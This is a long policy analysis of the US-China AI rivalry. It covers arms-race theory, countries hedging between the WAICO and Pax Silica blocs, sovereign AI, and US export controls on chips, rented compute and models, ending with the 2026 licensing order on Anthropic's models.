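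A lead in one area of AI does not automatically carry over to another. The company with the best model for analysing spreadsheets may know nothing about building robots. Kahl thinks the best American models are already only slightly better than the best Chinese ones at translation, routine coding and customer service. He expects an "asymmetric" bipolarity, in which each country leads in different parts of AI and neither wins outright.

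Kahl rejects the idea of a single race but still does not think the United States can relax. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful AI chip. Kahl warns that such sales could help Chinese companies spread their technology abroad and build AI into machines.

Unlike Kahl, Späth thinks the two superpowers are in a "first-past-the-post" contest, in which better models, more compute and more talent help decide who dominates. But he criticizes other governments for trying to copy them. By some estimates, fewer than 1,000 people in the world can build and advance frontier models, and training such an expert takes about a decade. A government that wants AI for its own services can adapt an open-weight model for much less than it would cost to build a frontier model.

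Späth compares open models to a rubber band, because leading labs pull ahead and open models then snap back. He reports that open models now catch up within three to six months, compared with more than six in early 2024. The shorter gap helps smaller countries, but it is hard to reconcile with his view of the superpowers. If others can match a leading model within half a year, the country that builds it first would have to benefit very quickly to gain a decisive advantage.

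### No finish line

The White House's AI Action Plan compares AI to the space race, which the United States won by landing people on the Moon. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, two law professors, Arbel and Tokson (2026), reply that AI has no comparable finish line, because new abilities keep arriving and rivals keep copying them. In their view, a leader could make its advantage permanent only by disabling its rival through conquest, destruction or a threat terrible enough to force submission. Arbel and Tokson think politicians who have this in mind should say so.

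Copying is easy partly because rivals can learn from the leader's products, and a leader that moves faster gives them more to learn from. They can learn what is possible even when the methods are secret. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering, without revealing how it worked. Competitors now knew that the approach was viable, and DeepSeek released a reasoning model four months later. Rivals can also distil a model, which means training their own on its answers. Anthropic says that three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distil its models, in more than 16 million exchanges.

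Some technologies are much harder to copy. Arbel and Tokson accept that the makers of stealth aircraft and of the most advanced lithography machines have stayed ahead for decades, because a rival would need factories, enormous investment and practical skills that nobody can download. AI depends on those lithography machines for its chips, so the argument from copying is more convincing for models than for hardware.

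### Power from putting AI to use

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that general-purpose technologies shift power towards the countries that spread them through the whole economy, even if others invented them. Germany led the new chemical industry in the late nineteenth century, but in Ding's account the United States became the leading economic power because it spread machine-based manufacturing across many industries and trained a broad base of mechanical engineers to run it. By this reasoning, a country needs technical colleges and competent engineers in ordinary companies at least as much as it needs a few brilliant labs.

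Countries that adopt a major technology late can fall far behind. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives historical figures in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). From 1830 to 1890 output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, but grew by only 7% in Russia. China's share of world manufacturing fell from about a third in 1790 to 6% in 1900. But these countries industrialised decades apart and differed in much besides technology. The figures are evidence of the danger of missing a technology altogether, not of the effects of a lag of several months.

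China's published policy concentrates on adoption. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that China's AI+ Initiative, its main blueprint for using AI across industries, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 does mention general AI, but only to state that China will explore its "development paths". The government also has not gathered the country's compute into one place, which a serious state project would require.

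A plan to spread AI can still fail. Ding himself has argued that China is better at producing new technology than at getting its whole economy to use it.

### Does AI pass the test for an arms race?

Scharre tests the phrase "AI arms race" against a definition that the political scientist Michael Wallace published in 1979. It has three main conditions:

- The rivals have roughly comparable capabilities, and their foreign and defence policies depend heavily on each other.
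- Their military spending grows abnormally fast at the same time. Growth of 4 to 5% a year after inflation is normal, while in an arms race it exceeds 10% and may reach 25%.
- The growth comes from the rivalry itself and not from domestic causes.

The United States and China arguably meet the first condition, but Scharre says AI clearly fails the one on spending. The Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, or 0.7% of its budget. With a total budget of $700 billion, AI spending would have had to grow about eightfold in one year to raise the budget's growth from 5% to 10%. In an October 2025 interview with Rodriguez, Scharre put AI's share of the budget at roughly 1%.

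The result looks different for AI spending alone. According to Transformer, the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or about 31% a year. But small budgets often grow quickly, and Wallace's threshold applies to military spending as a whole. These figures also cover only the United States, and an arms race requires at least two countries.

The gap between $5 billion for 2020 and $800 million for 2021 shows how much the total depends on what one counts. AI is also harder to count than battleships, because it may be a small part of a drone, a repair schedule or a program that sorts satellite photographs.

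Private companies spend far more on AI than the Pentagon does, but Scharre leaves out most of that spending because it does not pay for weapons. That distinction was more reassuring in 2021 than it is now, because the Pentagon has since used a commercial chatbot to help choose targets in Iran. An army can therefore become much more capable without a large AI budget of its own. AI still fails Wallace's test for an arms race, but the test is based on military spending and misses some of the capability that armies gain from commercial AI.

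### The race for speed in war

Many scholars who reject "arms race" as a name for the whole contest accept that rivals can race in military uses of AI. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, think such a race is already happening. Armies try out AI in smaller wars, and others learn from the results. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea share these lessons with one another.

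Späth's examples show why speed matters. Before Israel's forces had targeting software, they produced 50 targets a year in Gaza. With it, they could produce about 100 a day. Some Ukrainian drones can lock on to a target and strike it after jamming has cut the link to their pilot. Ukraine says a person still approves each strike, but that approval is becoming the slowest step.

Scharre describes a possible "arms race in speed", in which each army automates to keep up with the other, and both end up with less control over the fighting and no advantage. He uses "arms race" as biologists do, for predators and prey that keep evolving to outdo each other.

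Automated trading within milliseconds has similarly contributed to "flash crashes" in financial markets. Regulators now halt trading automatically when prices move too fast, but no regulator can halt a war. Scharre expects the shift in warfare to take decades, though, and thinks armies have good reasons to keep people in command. An agreement to slow frontier models would not by itself stop this race, because a drone can find a target without a frontier model.

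### Do arms races lead to war?

Wallace thought arms races very often led to war. He looked at 99 international disputes and found that almost all of those preceded by an arms race became wars, while very few of the others did. Paul Diehl re-examined the question in 1983 and found no clear link. Susan Sample's *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) then tried to settle the matter by combining different measures of arms races with different lists of disputes. The table gives one result from each study.

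| Study | Disputes after an arms race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wallace, 1979 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl, 1983 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample, 1997 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

The results differ mainly because the researchers counted differently. Wallace multiplied the two countries' rates of military growth, so one country's build-up could look like a race. Growth of 25% on one side and 4% on the other gives the same product as 10% on both. He also counted each pair of countries in the world wars as a separate case, including the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, when the Second World War was almost over. After Diehl changed the measure and the list of disputes, the remaining difference was small enough to be due to chance.

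Sample found a link between arms races and war with every measure and list she used, and the link held when she removed the contested cases from the world wars. In the table, the disputes she studied were about three times as likely to become wars if an arms race came first. But nearly three quarters of the disputes that followed an arms race ended without war.

It is also unclear whether the arms caused the wars. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, called for research into whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious. For example, two countries may arm, and later fight, because they claim the same province. The studies also include only disputes that had already broken out, so they cannot count any that a build-up prevented. Still, disputes did not end peacefully more often after an arms race in any of the three studies, as they should have if preparing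 for war kept the peace.

The studies behind these percentages measured the growth of armed forces, and AI is still a small part of military budgets, so the percentages do not give the odds of a war over AI. The results would become more relevant if both countries also began to expand their armed forces quickly.

### Who gains from talk of a race

AI companies have warned politicians about China for years, often while asking for something. An article in Transformer draws on a forthcoming paper that its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others. According to the article, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government funding. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a California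 AI safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on Trump's AI plan, including in its case for looser copyright rules.

Companies have used rivalry with China to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls so that China falls behind, while Nvidia says that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Such claims are therefore worth checking carefully, though a warning can be true even if the company giving it profits from it. Transformer, which has its own connection to the debate, discloses that its main funder also financed two research organisations that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking on China.

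Ó hÉigeartaigh also claims that the story of a race to decisive advantage is a "dangerous fiction" that could come true because people believe it. Arbel and Tokson agree, arguing that each side's response to the other would seem to prove that the race was real. A little evidence of this effect comes from a 2025 conference in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant said that the American plan's opening words about a race for "global dominance" made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

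However, American companies probably did not start the rivalry, because American alarm followed China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI. Companies also no longer control the argument. Since September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have supported a slower pace, and President Trump has cited the race with China as a reason to reject it.

Belief in a race can do harm even if no race exists. Scharre warned in Foreign Affairs (2019) that this belief could make countries rush to deploy unsafe AI. Armed forces sometimes cut tests even when they have no rival to beat. Under schedule pressure, the developers of the American V-22 Osprey aircraft ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people.

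### If AI takes over AI research

A finish line might exist after all if recursive self-improvement turned a small lead into a large one. That depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder.

Suppose that two labs follow the same path seven months apart, which is roughly the average gap between American and Chinese models, and that the first doubling of an AI's ability takes seven months. Three things could happen next:

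- Each doubling takes another seven months. The leader stays one doubling ahead.
- Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. By month 13 the leader has completed three doublings and its rival has not finished one.
- Each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. The leader completes its third doubling in month 49 and its rival in month 56. The leader then needs until month 105 to complete another.

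The race would have something like a finish line only if progress accelerated, and even then the leader would have to turn its advantage into power before physical limits slowed it down. Arbel and Tokson think progress is more likely to get harder. Developers have needed ever larger increases in compute for each gain, and shortages of chips and electricity would hold back even an AI that was good at research.

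Their answer is weaker than it looks, because the American side has its largest lead in chips. A hardware shortage could keep China behind even if it slowed both countries. Copying might also become harder, because rivals learn from the products a lab sells, and a lab whose AI was improving quickly could keep its best models to itself. China would then have to rely more on spying, which Arbel and Tokson expect to work because many AI companies have poor security.

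Governments are already acting on one answer or another. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that people who put frontier research first assume that breakthroughs build on each other and are hard to copy. If that assumption is right, the gap between American and Chinese models should grow well beyond seven months. A steady or shrinking gap would support Kahl's view. However, outsiders can compare only released models, so they might be late to notice a sudden lead.

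## Countries that refuse to choose, and whether the blocs will hold

Most governments will never build a frontier model, so they have to decide whom to buy from, and many want to buy from both the United States and China. "Everyone is hedging," says Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, in an October 2026 report in the Indian newspaper Business Standard.

### Why deal with both sides

In August 2026 Bobur Khodjaev, an aide to Uzbekistan's president, told a forum in Tashkent that American companies had the best chips and models, while Chinese open-source models were much cheaper. "And we would like to have access to both," he said, according to Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026). Uzbekistan has signed the WAICO agreement and also wants closer cooperation with the United States.

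Relying on one supplier is also risky, and both sides gave customers reason to worry in the summer of 2026. Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War* (2026) recounts that American export controls led to the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June, and that Reuters reported a month later that Chinese officials were considering limits on foreigners' access to some Chinese AI. India signed the Pax Silica Declaration in February, but in *India Signs the Pax Silica* (2026), Bhandari expects the country to keep guarding against "crippling dependence" on American technology. He thinks Washington should promise not to withdraw that technology arbitrarily.

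A state that both sides want can also bargain. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, calls such states "swing countries". He thinks Beijing courts them harder because it is still building a coalition, while Washington already has a network of allies. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates made access to American chips a main topic of Trump's visits.

Countries can bargain only if they have something to offer, such as minerals, cheap power or money. Bargaining works best before a country has bought anything, because a government that has filled its data centres with one side's chips can no longer credibly threaten to buy elsewhere.

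### What the hedgers get

**Kazakhstan** has gone furthest. Oil makes up about half of its exports, and the government hopes AI will become another export industry. RUSI lists what the country gets from American companies. Both national supercomputers run on Nvidia chips. The American developer Firebird plans a $10 billion data-centre complex with 100,000 AI chips in the coal town of Ekibastuz. Developers built the two main Kazakh-language models on open weights from Meta, and Google has agreed to run part of its cloud from Astana.

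China offers Kazakhstan investment and joint research. Kazakh officials put Chinese direct investment at a record $2.8 billion in 2025, though that figure seems to include more than AI. On 18 August, four days after the leak of the American draft letter telling countries to choose, the two countries' academies of sciences agreed to build an AI research platform. They are also working on models for managing water. WAICO gives Kazakhstan a voice in setting standards, and the country has offered to host the organisation's first meeting and a regional office, according to The Astana Times' *Why Kazakhstan’s WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions* (2026).

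This gives Kazakhstan more partners, but not necessarily more security. The wait for an American export licence delayed its first supercomputer, and a Chinese research platform could not have replaced the missing chips. ANKASAM, a Turkish think tank, argues that Central Asian states have not yet diversified their suppliers by balancing between powers, because China still dominates the region's digital infrastructure. A country that gets its chips from one side and its networks from the other can lose either, and neither supplier can replace what the other provides.

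RUSI counts Kazakhstan as the only state in both groupings, but The Astana Times also lists Qatar as a signatory of the WAICO agreement. If that is right, Qatar belongs to WAICO and is also one of the ten governments behind the San Francisco Declaration.

**Indonesia** has joined WAICO but not Pax Silica. Mari Pangestu, vice chair of its National Economic Council, says the country should be able to belong to both and "choose the best system". American firms already invest there, and in 2024 Microsoft promised $1.7 billion for cloud and AI. Indonesia's main bargaining asset is its nickel and copper, but Chinese companies control most of its nickel refining, which reduces what it can offer Washington.

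**Singapore** was among the first to sign the Pax Silica Declaration, and Anthropic is opening an office there, but the government says it is also considering joining WAICO. The Standard's *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'* describes Singapore's aim as interoperability, meaning that American and Chinese AI systems should be able to work together. Washington could expel Kazakhstan from Pax Silica and lose little, but Singapore is the centre of Southeast Asia's computing network and would be much harder to replace.

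Saudi Arabia combines American and Chinese technology more directly. In September 2026 its state-backed AI company, Humain, launched a platform built on a Chinese company's open model, and the kingdom also has a deal with Nvidia for advanced chips. It did not need to join WAICO to do this. It has less freedom in choosing chips, because buying Huawei's would risk American retaliation. Japan, one of Washington's closest allies, may end up with a similar mix. Takahiro Tsuchiya, a professor in Kyoto, expects it to accept cheap Chinese models for "lower-risk applications".

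**The European Union** wants to join one side and also build an alternative to both. It signed the Pax Silica Declaration only after settling a disagreement with France, according to Yurieva's *Who moves next in the global AI race?*. It gets chips and cloud services from American companies, and refined minerals and cheap open models from China. Its investment programme aims to mobilise €200 billion, but foreign companies will own much of what gets built. Microsoft and the British company Nscale, for example, are behind a huge AI campus in Portugal. European investment firms put $6.8 billion into local AI companies in 2025 and $6.2 billion into American ones.

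The French start-up Mistral, Europe's best-known AI developer, released a model in October 2026 that outperforms some advanced Chinese ones, so Europe can make a competitive model even if it trails the frontier. But Mistral relies on Nvidia's chips, which leaves it exposed to American export rules.

### Chinese money and public trust

China has given grants or loans for projects that use or enable AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries, according to AidData, a research lab at the American university William & Mary. Nigeria, Zambia, Ghana and Bangladesh are among the largest recipients.

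The word "enable" makes this a broad count. An earlier AidData database, made with the RAND Corporation, covered 155 projects from 2000 to 2017 worth nearly $4.5 billion. Data centres and fibre-optic cables dominated the early years, while facial recognition and medical diagnosis became more common later (Solomon 2023, *AidData and RAND release new dataset, report on China’s AI exports*). AidData's pages give inconsistent country counts for those projects, either 51 or 65. The newer figure of 77 probably draws on a larger AidData dataset that ends in 2023. That figure reflects how widely China has financed digital projects, not how many countries run Chinese AI today.

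The average project in the earlier database cost about $29 million, a tiny fraction of the planned cost of Kazakhstan's data centres. Small projects can still be useful. Xinhua describes water sensors and feeding drones on Cambodian shrimp farms, and a Huawei system that looks for faults on South African railways. Its Brazilian example is weaker evidence of foreign demand, because the customer is a subsidiary of China's State Grid. DFRLab (2026), a research group at the Atlantic Council, lists privacy, surveillance and debt among the concerns about China's digital projects.

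The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked people whom they trust to regulate AI effectively. The table gives the median share across the countries surveyed.

| Trusted to regulate AI | Spring 2025, 25 countries | February–May 2026, 12 countries |
|---|---:|---:|
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 35% |
| China | 27% | 43% |

Pew Research Center's two surveys can't show whether trust in China as a regulator of AI has risen, because Pew asked in different countries each year. *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) covered nine EU members, while the 13,696 adults in *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026) lived mostly in middle-income countries such as Pakistan, Peru and Ghana. People in middle-income countries tend to like China more than people in high-income countries do, as Pew's *How do views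 of China differ across high- and middle-income countries?* (2026) found.

In the 2026 results, China was the most trusted of the three in five of the twelve places, including Malaysia and Pakistan, while the United States came first only in the Philippines. In half of the places, people trusted their own country more than any of the three. But public trust does not determine which side a government joins. Singaporeans trust China and the EU more than the United States, yet their government signed both the Pax Silica and San Francisco declarations.

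### Sovereign AI

Governments use the term "sovereign AI" for AI that they can run without another country's permission. Taken literally, the term would require a country to make its own chips, models and everything in between, which even the United States cannot do. In practice, most governments want enough capacity at home to limit the damage if a foreign supplier cuts them off.

A middle power, meaning a country with some influence but far less than the two leaders, can realistically own data centres, the electricity to run them, its public data and a copy of an open model, and can train engineers to adapt that model. ISSAI (2025), the Kazakh institute behind one of the country's language models, gives three reasons to do this even when better models are available by subscription. Leading models perform much worse in languages such as Kazakh, Thai and Urdu than in English, their standards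 for what is acceptable may not suit other cultures, and a subscription leaves the user dependent on a foreign company.

Advanced chips and frontier models are out of reach for nearly every other country. Anton Leicht and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, argue that this weakens even Britain and Germany, which have large economies and capable armed forces but no powerful frontier models of their own. Both countries may need to align with the United States to get data centres and chips. Leicht and Winter-Levy write that these countries' access to advanced AI "depends on the whims of policymakers in Washington and Beijing", and that they may have little influence over how AI develops.

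Open models make this dependence less severe, since a government keeps any model it has downloaded and new open models soon catch up with the leading ones. A government that lost access to the newest model could therefore run many public services on a slightly older one, though in cyber defence a few months could matter a great deal. This fallback depends on China continuing to publish its best models.

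Some people hope that partial ownership will bring influence. Diane Coyle, a professor of public policy at Cambridge, thinks middle powers can avoid joining either camp and so make AI more multipolar. Al Majalla is less sure, noting that Britain, France, India and others built their own nuclear weapons without ending the dominance of the two superpowers. Nuclear weapons at least protected their owners without further deliveries from abroad, whereas data centres need new chips every few years. The sovereign AI that most countries can afford gives them time and some bargaining power, but not independence.

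More suppliers would help countries avoid choosing between the American and Chinese blocs. Dhanani (2026), in *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary*, points to India and the Gulf states, which are starting to offer AI technology to other developing countries. But India's computing power still comes from Nvidia and Google chips, so its customers would depend indirectly on American hardware.

### What could force a choice

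Exclusivity conditions are the most direct threat. By October the State Department was saying on the record that a country could not be a trusted partner in Pax Silica while "substantively engaging" in a rival initiative. That wording leaves room for a country that signs the WAICO agreement and then does little with it. Washington could enforce the condition by refusing chip licences, but that would push the country towards China, and the United States could lose a mineral supplier.

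**Incompatible hardware and software** could divide countries into blocs even if no government demands it. Developers tune AI software for particular chips, and moving it from Nvidia's programming tools to Huawei's takes skilled work. For now, open models can generally run on either company's chips. But if American export controls lead Chinese labs to design new models mainly for Huawei chips, those models may run poorly on the Nvidia chips that most other countries own, which would make Humain's combination harder to copy.

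For now, few countries could switch to an entirely Chinese stack even if they wanted to. Bhandari notes that Chinese companies are short of chips and have given up markets such as India to meet demand at home.

**Security rules** can also limit hedging one use at a time. Australia banned DeepSeek from government devices in February 2025 but did not ban private use. The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule on rented chips puts pressure on data centres that serve both American and Chinese customers. If governments extend such bans to banks, hospitals and power companies, hedging will become too complicated for many firms.

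**A crisis over Taiwan** would be a far harsher test of the blocs. A war or blockade could stop production of nearly all the most advanced chips, including those for American companies. Existing data centres would keep running, but Washington would probably reserve any new chips for itself and its closest allies. It might also impose sanctions on China, and Beijing could withhold refined minerals from countries that joined in.

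Even in a Taiwan crisis, governments might not divide neatly into two blocs. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, most countries in Asia, Africa and Latin America imposed no sanctions, but many of their banks dropped Russian business for fear of American penalties. Companies might likewise have to choose a side over Taiwan, even if their governments refused to.

### The Huawei precedent

The closest precedent is the US campaign against Huawei's equipment for 5G mobile networks, which US officials said China could use for spying. Australia banned Huawei in August 2018. US officials then warned other allies that the United States might share less intelligence with countries that used the equipment.

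Britain resisted at first, and in January 2020 it allowed Huawei to supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of its networks. After Washington restricted Huawei's access to chips in May, British security officials decided they could no longer vouch for the company's future equipment. In July the government gave operators until the end of 2027 to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks. Germany reached an agreement with its operators only in 2024, with deadlines running to 2029.

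Most countries outside the American alliances ignored the campaign against Huawei, which went on building networks in the Gulf, Africa and Southeast Asia. The United Arab Emirates kept Huawei even though this complicated its purchase of American F-35 fighter jets, and it suspended talks on the jets in 2021. India left Huawei out of its 5G trials that year, after a deadly border clash with China in 2020. Bhandari expects India to decide about Chinese AI in the same way, for its own reasons rather than at Washington's request.

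The Huawei case suggests that close allies will eventually follow Washington on equipment they consider sensitive, but slowly and to different degrees. It also suggests that restricting a Chinese company's supplies can achieve more than urging its customers not to buy from it. Countries that do not rely on the United States for their defence will probably keep buying from both sides for as long as they can.

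The 5G precedent is a poor guide to chips, because the United States had no major 5G supplier of its own and could only recommend European or South Korean equipment. In AI, it controls the chips that other countries most want. The United Arab Emirates would not give up Huawei to get American fighter jets, but it was more flexible when AI was at stake. In 2023 the Emirati company G42 said it would phase out Chinese hardware to keep its American partners, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024.

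Allies may also do less to restrict Chinese models than the telecoms precedent suggests. Telecoms suppliers keep updating their equipment and can often access it remotely, while a downloaded model has no such link to its developer. The model could still contain hidden flaws or biases, but a company can replace it in days or weeks. Governments can therefore put off a decision about models, which they could not do with antennas that last for a decade.

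### Signs that the blocs are hardening or loosening

The United States can probably keep most countries on American chips for as long as Huawei has few to export. It is much less likely to stop them from using Chinese models or joining WAICO. WAICO looks likely to last because it has asked little of its members. Yurieva expects the EU to stay in Pax Silica while continuing to build its own AI, though she does not rule out a split into two camps or a set of regional alternatives. The following developments would show whether the blocs are holding.

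| What to watch | Sign of hardening | Sign of loosening | Start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership of both groupings | Washington makes Kazakhstan choose | Singapore joins WAICO and stays in Pax Silica | Kazakhstan remains in both |
| American chip licences | Buyers must avoid Chinese models or leave WAICO | Washington licenses chips for countries that use both stacks | No such condition announced |
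| Restrictions on China | The San Francisco signatories adopt a common list | Each government keeps its own rules | No common list |
| Chinese open models | Beijing limits the best ones to partners | Labs keep publishing them for everyone | Reports in July of possible limits |
| Compatibility | New Chinese models run well only on Huawei chips | They run well on Nvidia chips too | Saudi Arabia still draws on both stacks |
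| WAICO standards | Members require them in ways that shut out American products | Members accept several standards | None known |

Kazakhstan will be an early test. It plans to bring 186 megawatts of data-centre capacity into use in 2027 and will presumably need American licences for the chips. If Washington grants them while Kazakhstan is still in WAICO, other governments will have good reason to ignore the warning against joining both. If Washington refuses, they will see that belonging to both can keep them from getting the chips they need.

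## Do export controls keep the lead or deepen the split?

American export controls have cut China's access to computing power, but they have also given its government a strong reason to do without American suppliers. Supporters of the controls stress the first effect and opponents the second. Their dispute is mostly about which effect is larger and how soon each appears.

### How the controls work

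The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the export controls, which are meant to restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage". A company needs a licence from BIS to export a listed chip, and BIS can refuse to grant one.

BIS uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP) to decide which chips to list. TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers the chip works on. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, well above the main threshold of 4,800.

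Chip companies can design products that fall just below an export-control threshold. The first rule, in October 2022, covered powerful chips only if they also had a very fast connection to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the connection and sold China otherwise similar products. A year later the US Bureau of Industry and Security replaced connection speed with performance density, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). Limiting performance density, which is total processing performance (TPP) divided by the area of the silicon, makes it harder to get around the rule by combining many small chips.

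Most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, so a rule about goods shipped from the United States would not cover them. Under the foreign direct product rule, Washington also controls goods made abroad with American technology or machines, even if they contain no American parts. TSMC's factories use American machines, so TSMC needs a licence to make an advanced AI chip for a Chinese company. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) applied the same approach to more chipmaking equipment and restricted high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei's AI chips need.

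Controls on chipmaking machines take longer to have an effect, but they limit what China can make for itself. In October 2023 BIS added equipment for certain chips below 16 nanometres to its controls, apparently to match Dutch and Japanese limits. China's SMIC cannot buy ASML's best machines, so it has to print the finest layers in several passes on older ones, which costs more and spoils more chips. The 2022 rule also restricted Americans from helping with such work anywhere in the world, according to Mondaq, so Chinese factories lost engineers as well as equipment.

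### From the first rule to the H200

Many changes since 2022 have closed gaps that companies found in the earlier rules. Some Chinese buyers were getting chips through third countries, so in October 2023 BIS extended the licence requirement to more than 40 countries. In 2024 researchers took apart one of Huawei's AI chips and found silicon from TSMC. In January 2025 BIS issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which told chip factories and packaging firms to check more carefully who was behind an order.

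The AI Diffusion Rule of the same month would have controlled exports of some models' trained parameters as well as chips. BIS dropped the parameter control when it withdrew the rule in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

Trump's policy has moved in both directions. In April 2025 his administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China with about half the threshold TPP. That summer it agreed to allow them again in return for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump also agreed to sales of the H200, which has the same TPP as the H100, more than three times the threshold.

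Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) sets out the terms BIS published in January 2026 for exporting H200 chips to China. BIS would judge each application on its merits instead of presuming refusal, as it had before. Nvidia could ship to China no more than half of what it sold to American customers for use in the United States. Each chip had to pass independent tests in the United States and was subject to a 25% tariff when it entered the country for them.

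Beijing then imposed its own restrictions on the trade. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba and Tencent, but deliveries were still negligible in July (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October, but announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them. It gave no reason. According to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, Reuters had found about 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong that still needed Beijing's permission to enter the mainland.

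The estimate of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Even at $20,000 each, the chips would cost $12 billion, five times the quarter's sales, so the estimate may be too high or many of the chips may be unsold. A Georgetown University researcher also says China largely refused deliveries before Nvidia stopped them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Sales could still resume. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for them, lost his job as Nvidia's chief executive in November and regained it on the 23rd with Trump's help.

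### The rule on rented chips

Chinese companies can also rent time on American chips abroad instead of importing them. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel called ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, a top customer of the American cloud companies Oracle and Google. He also said Malaysia was adding about three gigawatts of data centres within a few years, roughly as much capacity as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Much of that was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

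BIS (2026) describes the rule of 16 November 2026 as a way to keep companies from using data centres in third countries to circumvent the chip controls. The rule took effect on 19 November.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP (about 750 H100s) to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. BIS adds up the capacity of linked data centres, so nobody can avoid the limit by spreading one training run over several connected sites. A Chinese company could still rent smaller clusters at unconnected sites, which would be useful for running models but far too small to train a frontier model quickly.

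Katten notes that the rule also covers a customer that trains a model on a Chinese company's behalf. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which pick videos or products for users, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

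A second part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, even if no Chinese customer will use them. BIS chose these five because it thinks too many chips leak from them to China, and the government can add more countries, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.

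A Malaysian data-centre company therefore needs a licence for chips that Microsoft can import into Malaysia without one. This makes the rule easier to enforce, because Washington has more power over American companies, but it also pushes the five countries towards American cloud providers. The rule applies to Singapore despite its place in Pax Silica. Malaysia seems to have expected the pressure, since its trade minister said the week before the rule that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

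The rule may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale notes that BIS had backed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that power. The government is also divided. BIS said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule, which is unusual for an agency to say about its own regulation. Congress may push for more. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, called the rule "an important step" towards keeping chips out of the wrong hands.

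### Controls on models, and the dispute over distillation

Until 2026 Washington controlled exports of chips and machines but not access to models. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person could use its Fable 5 or Mythos 5 models. The order covered people from allied and rival countries alike, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

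The government was worried about a way round Fable 5's safeguards, but Anthropic replied that it had received only "verbal evidence of a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. On 26 June the department let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted all the controls on 30 June, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Gokkoyun, 2026).

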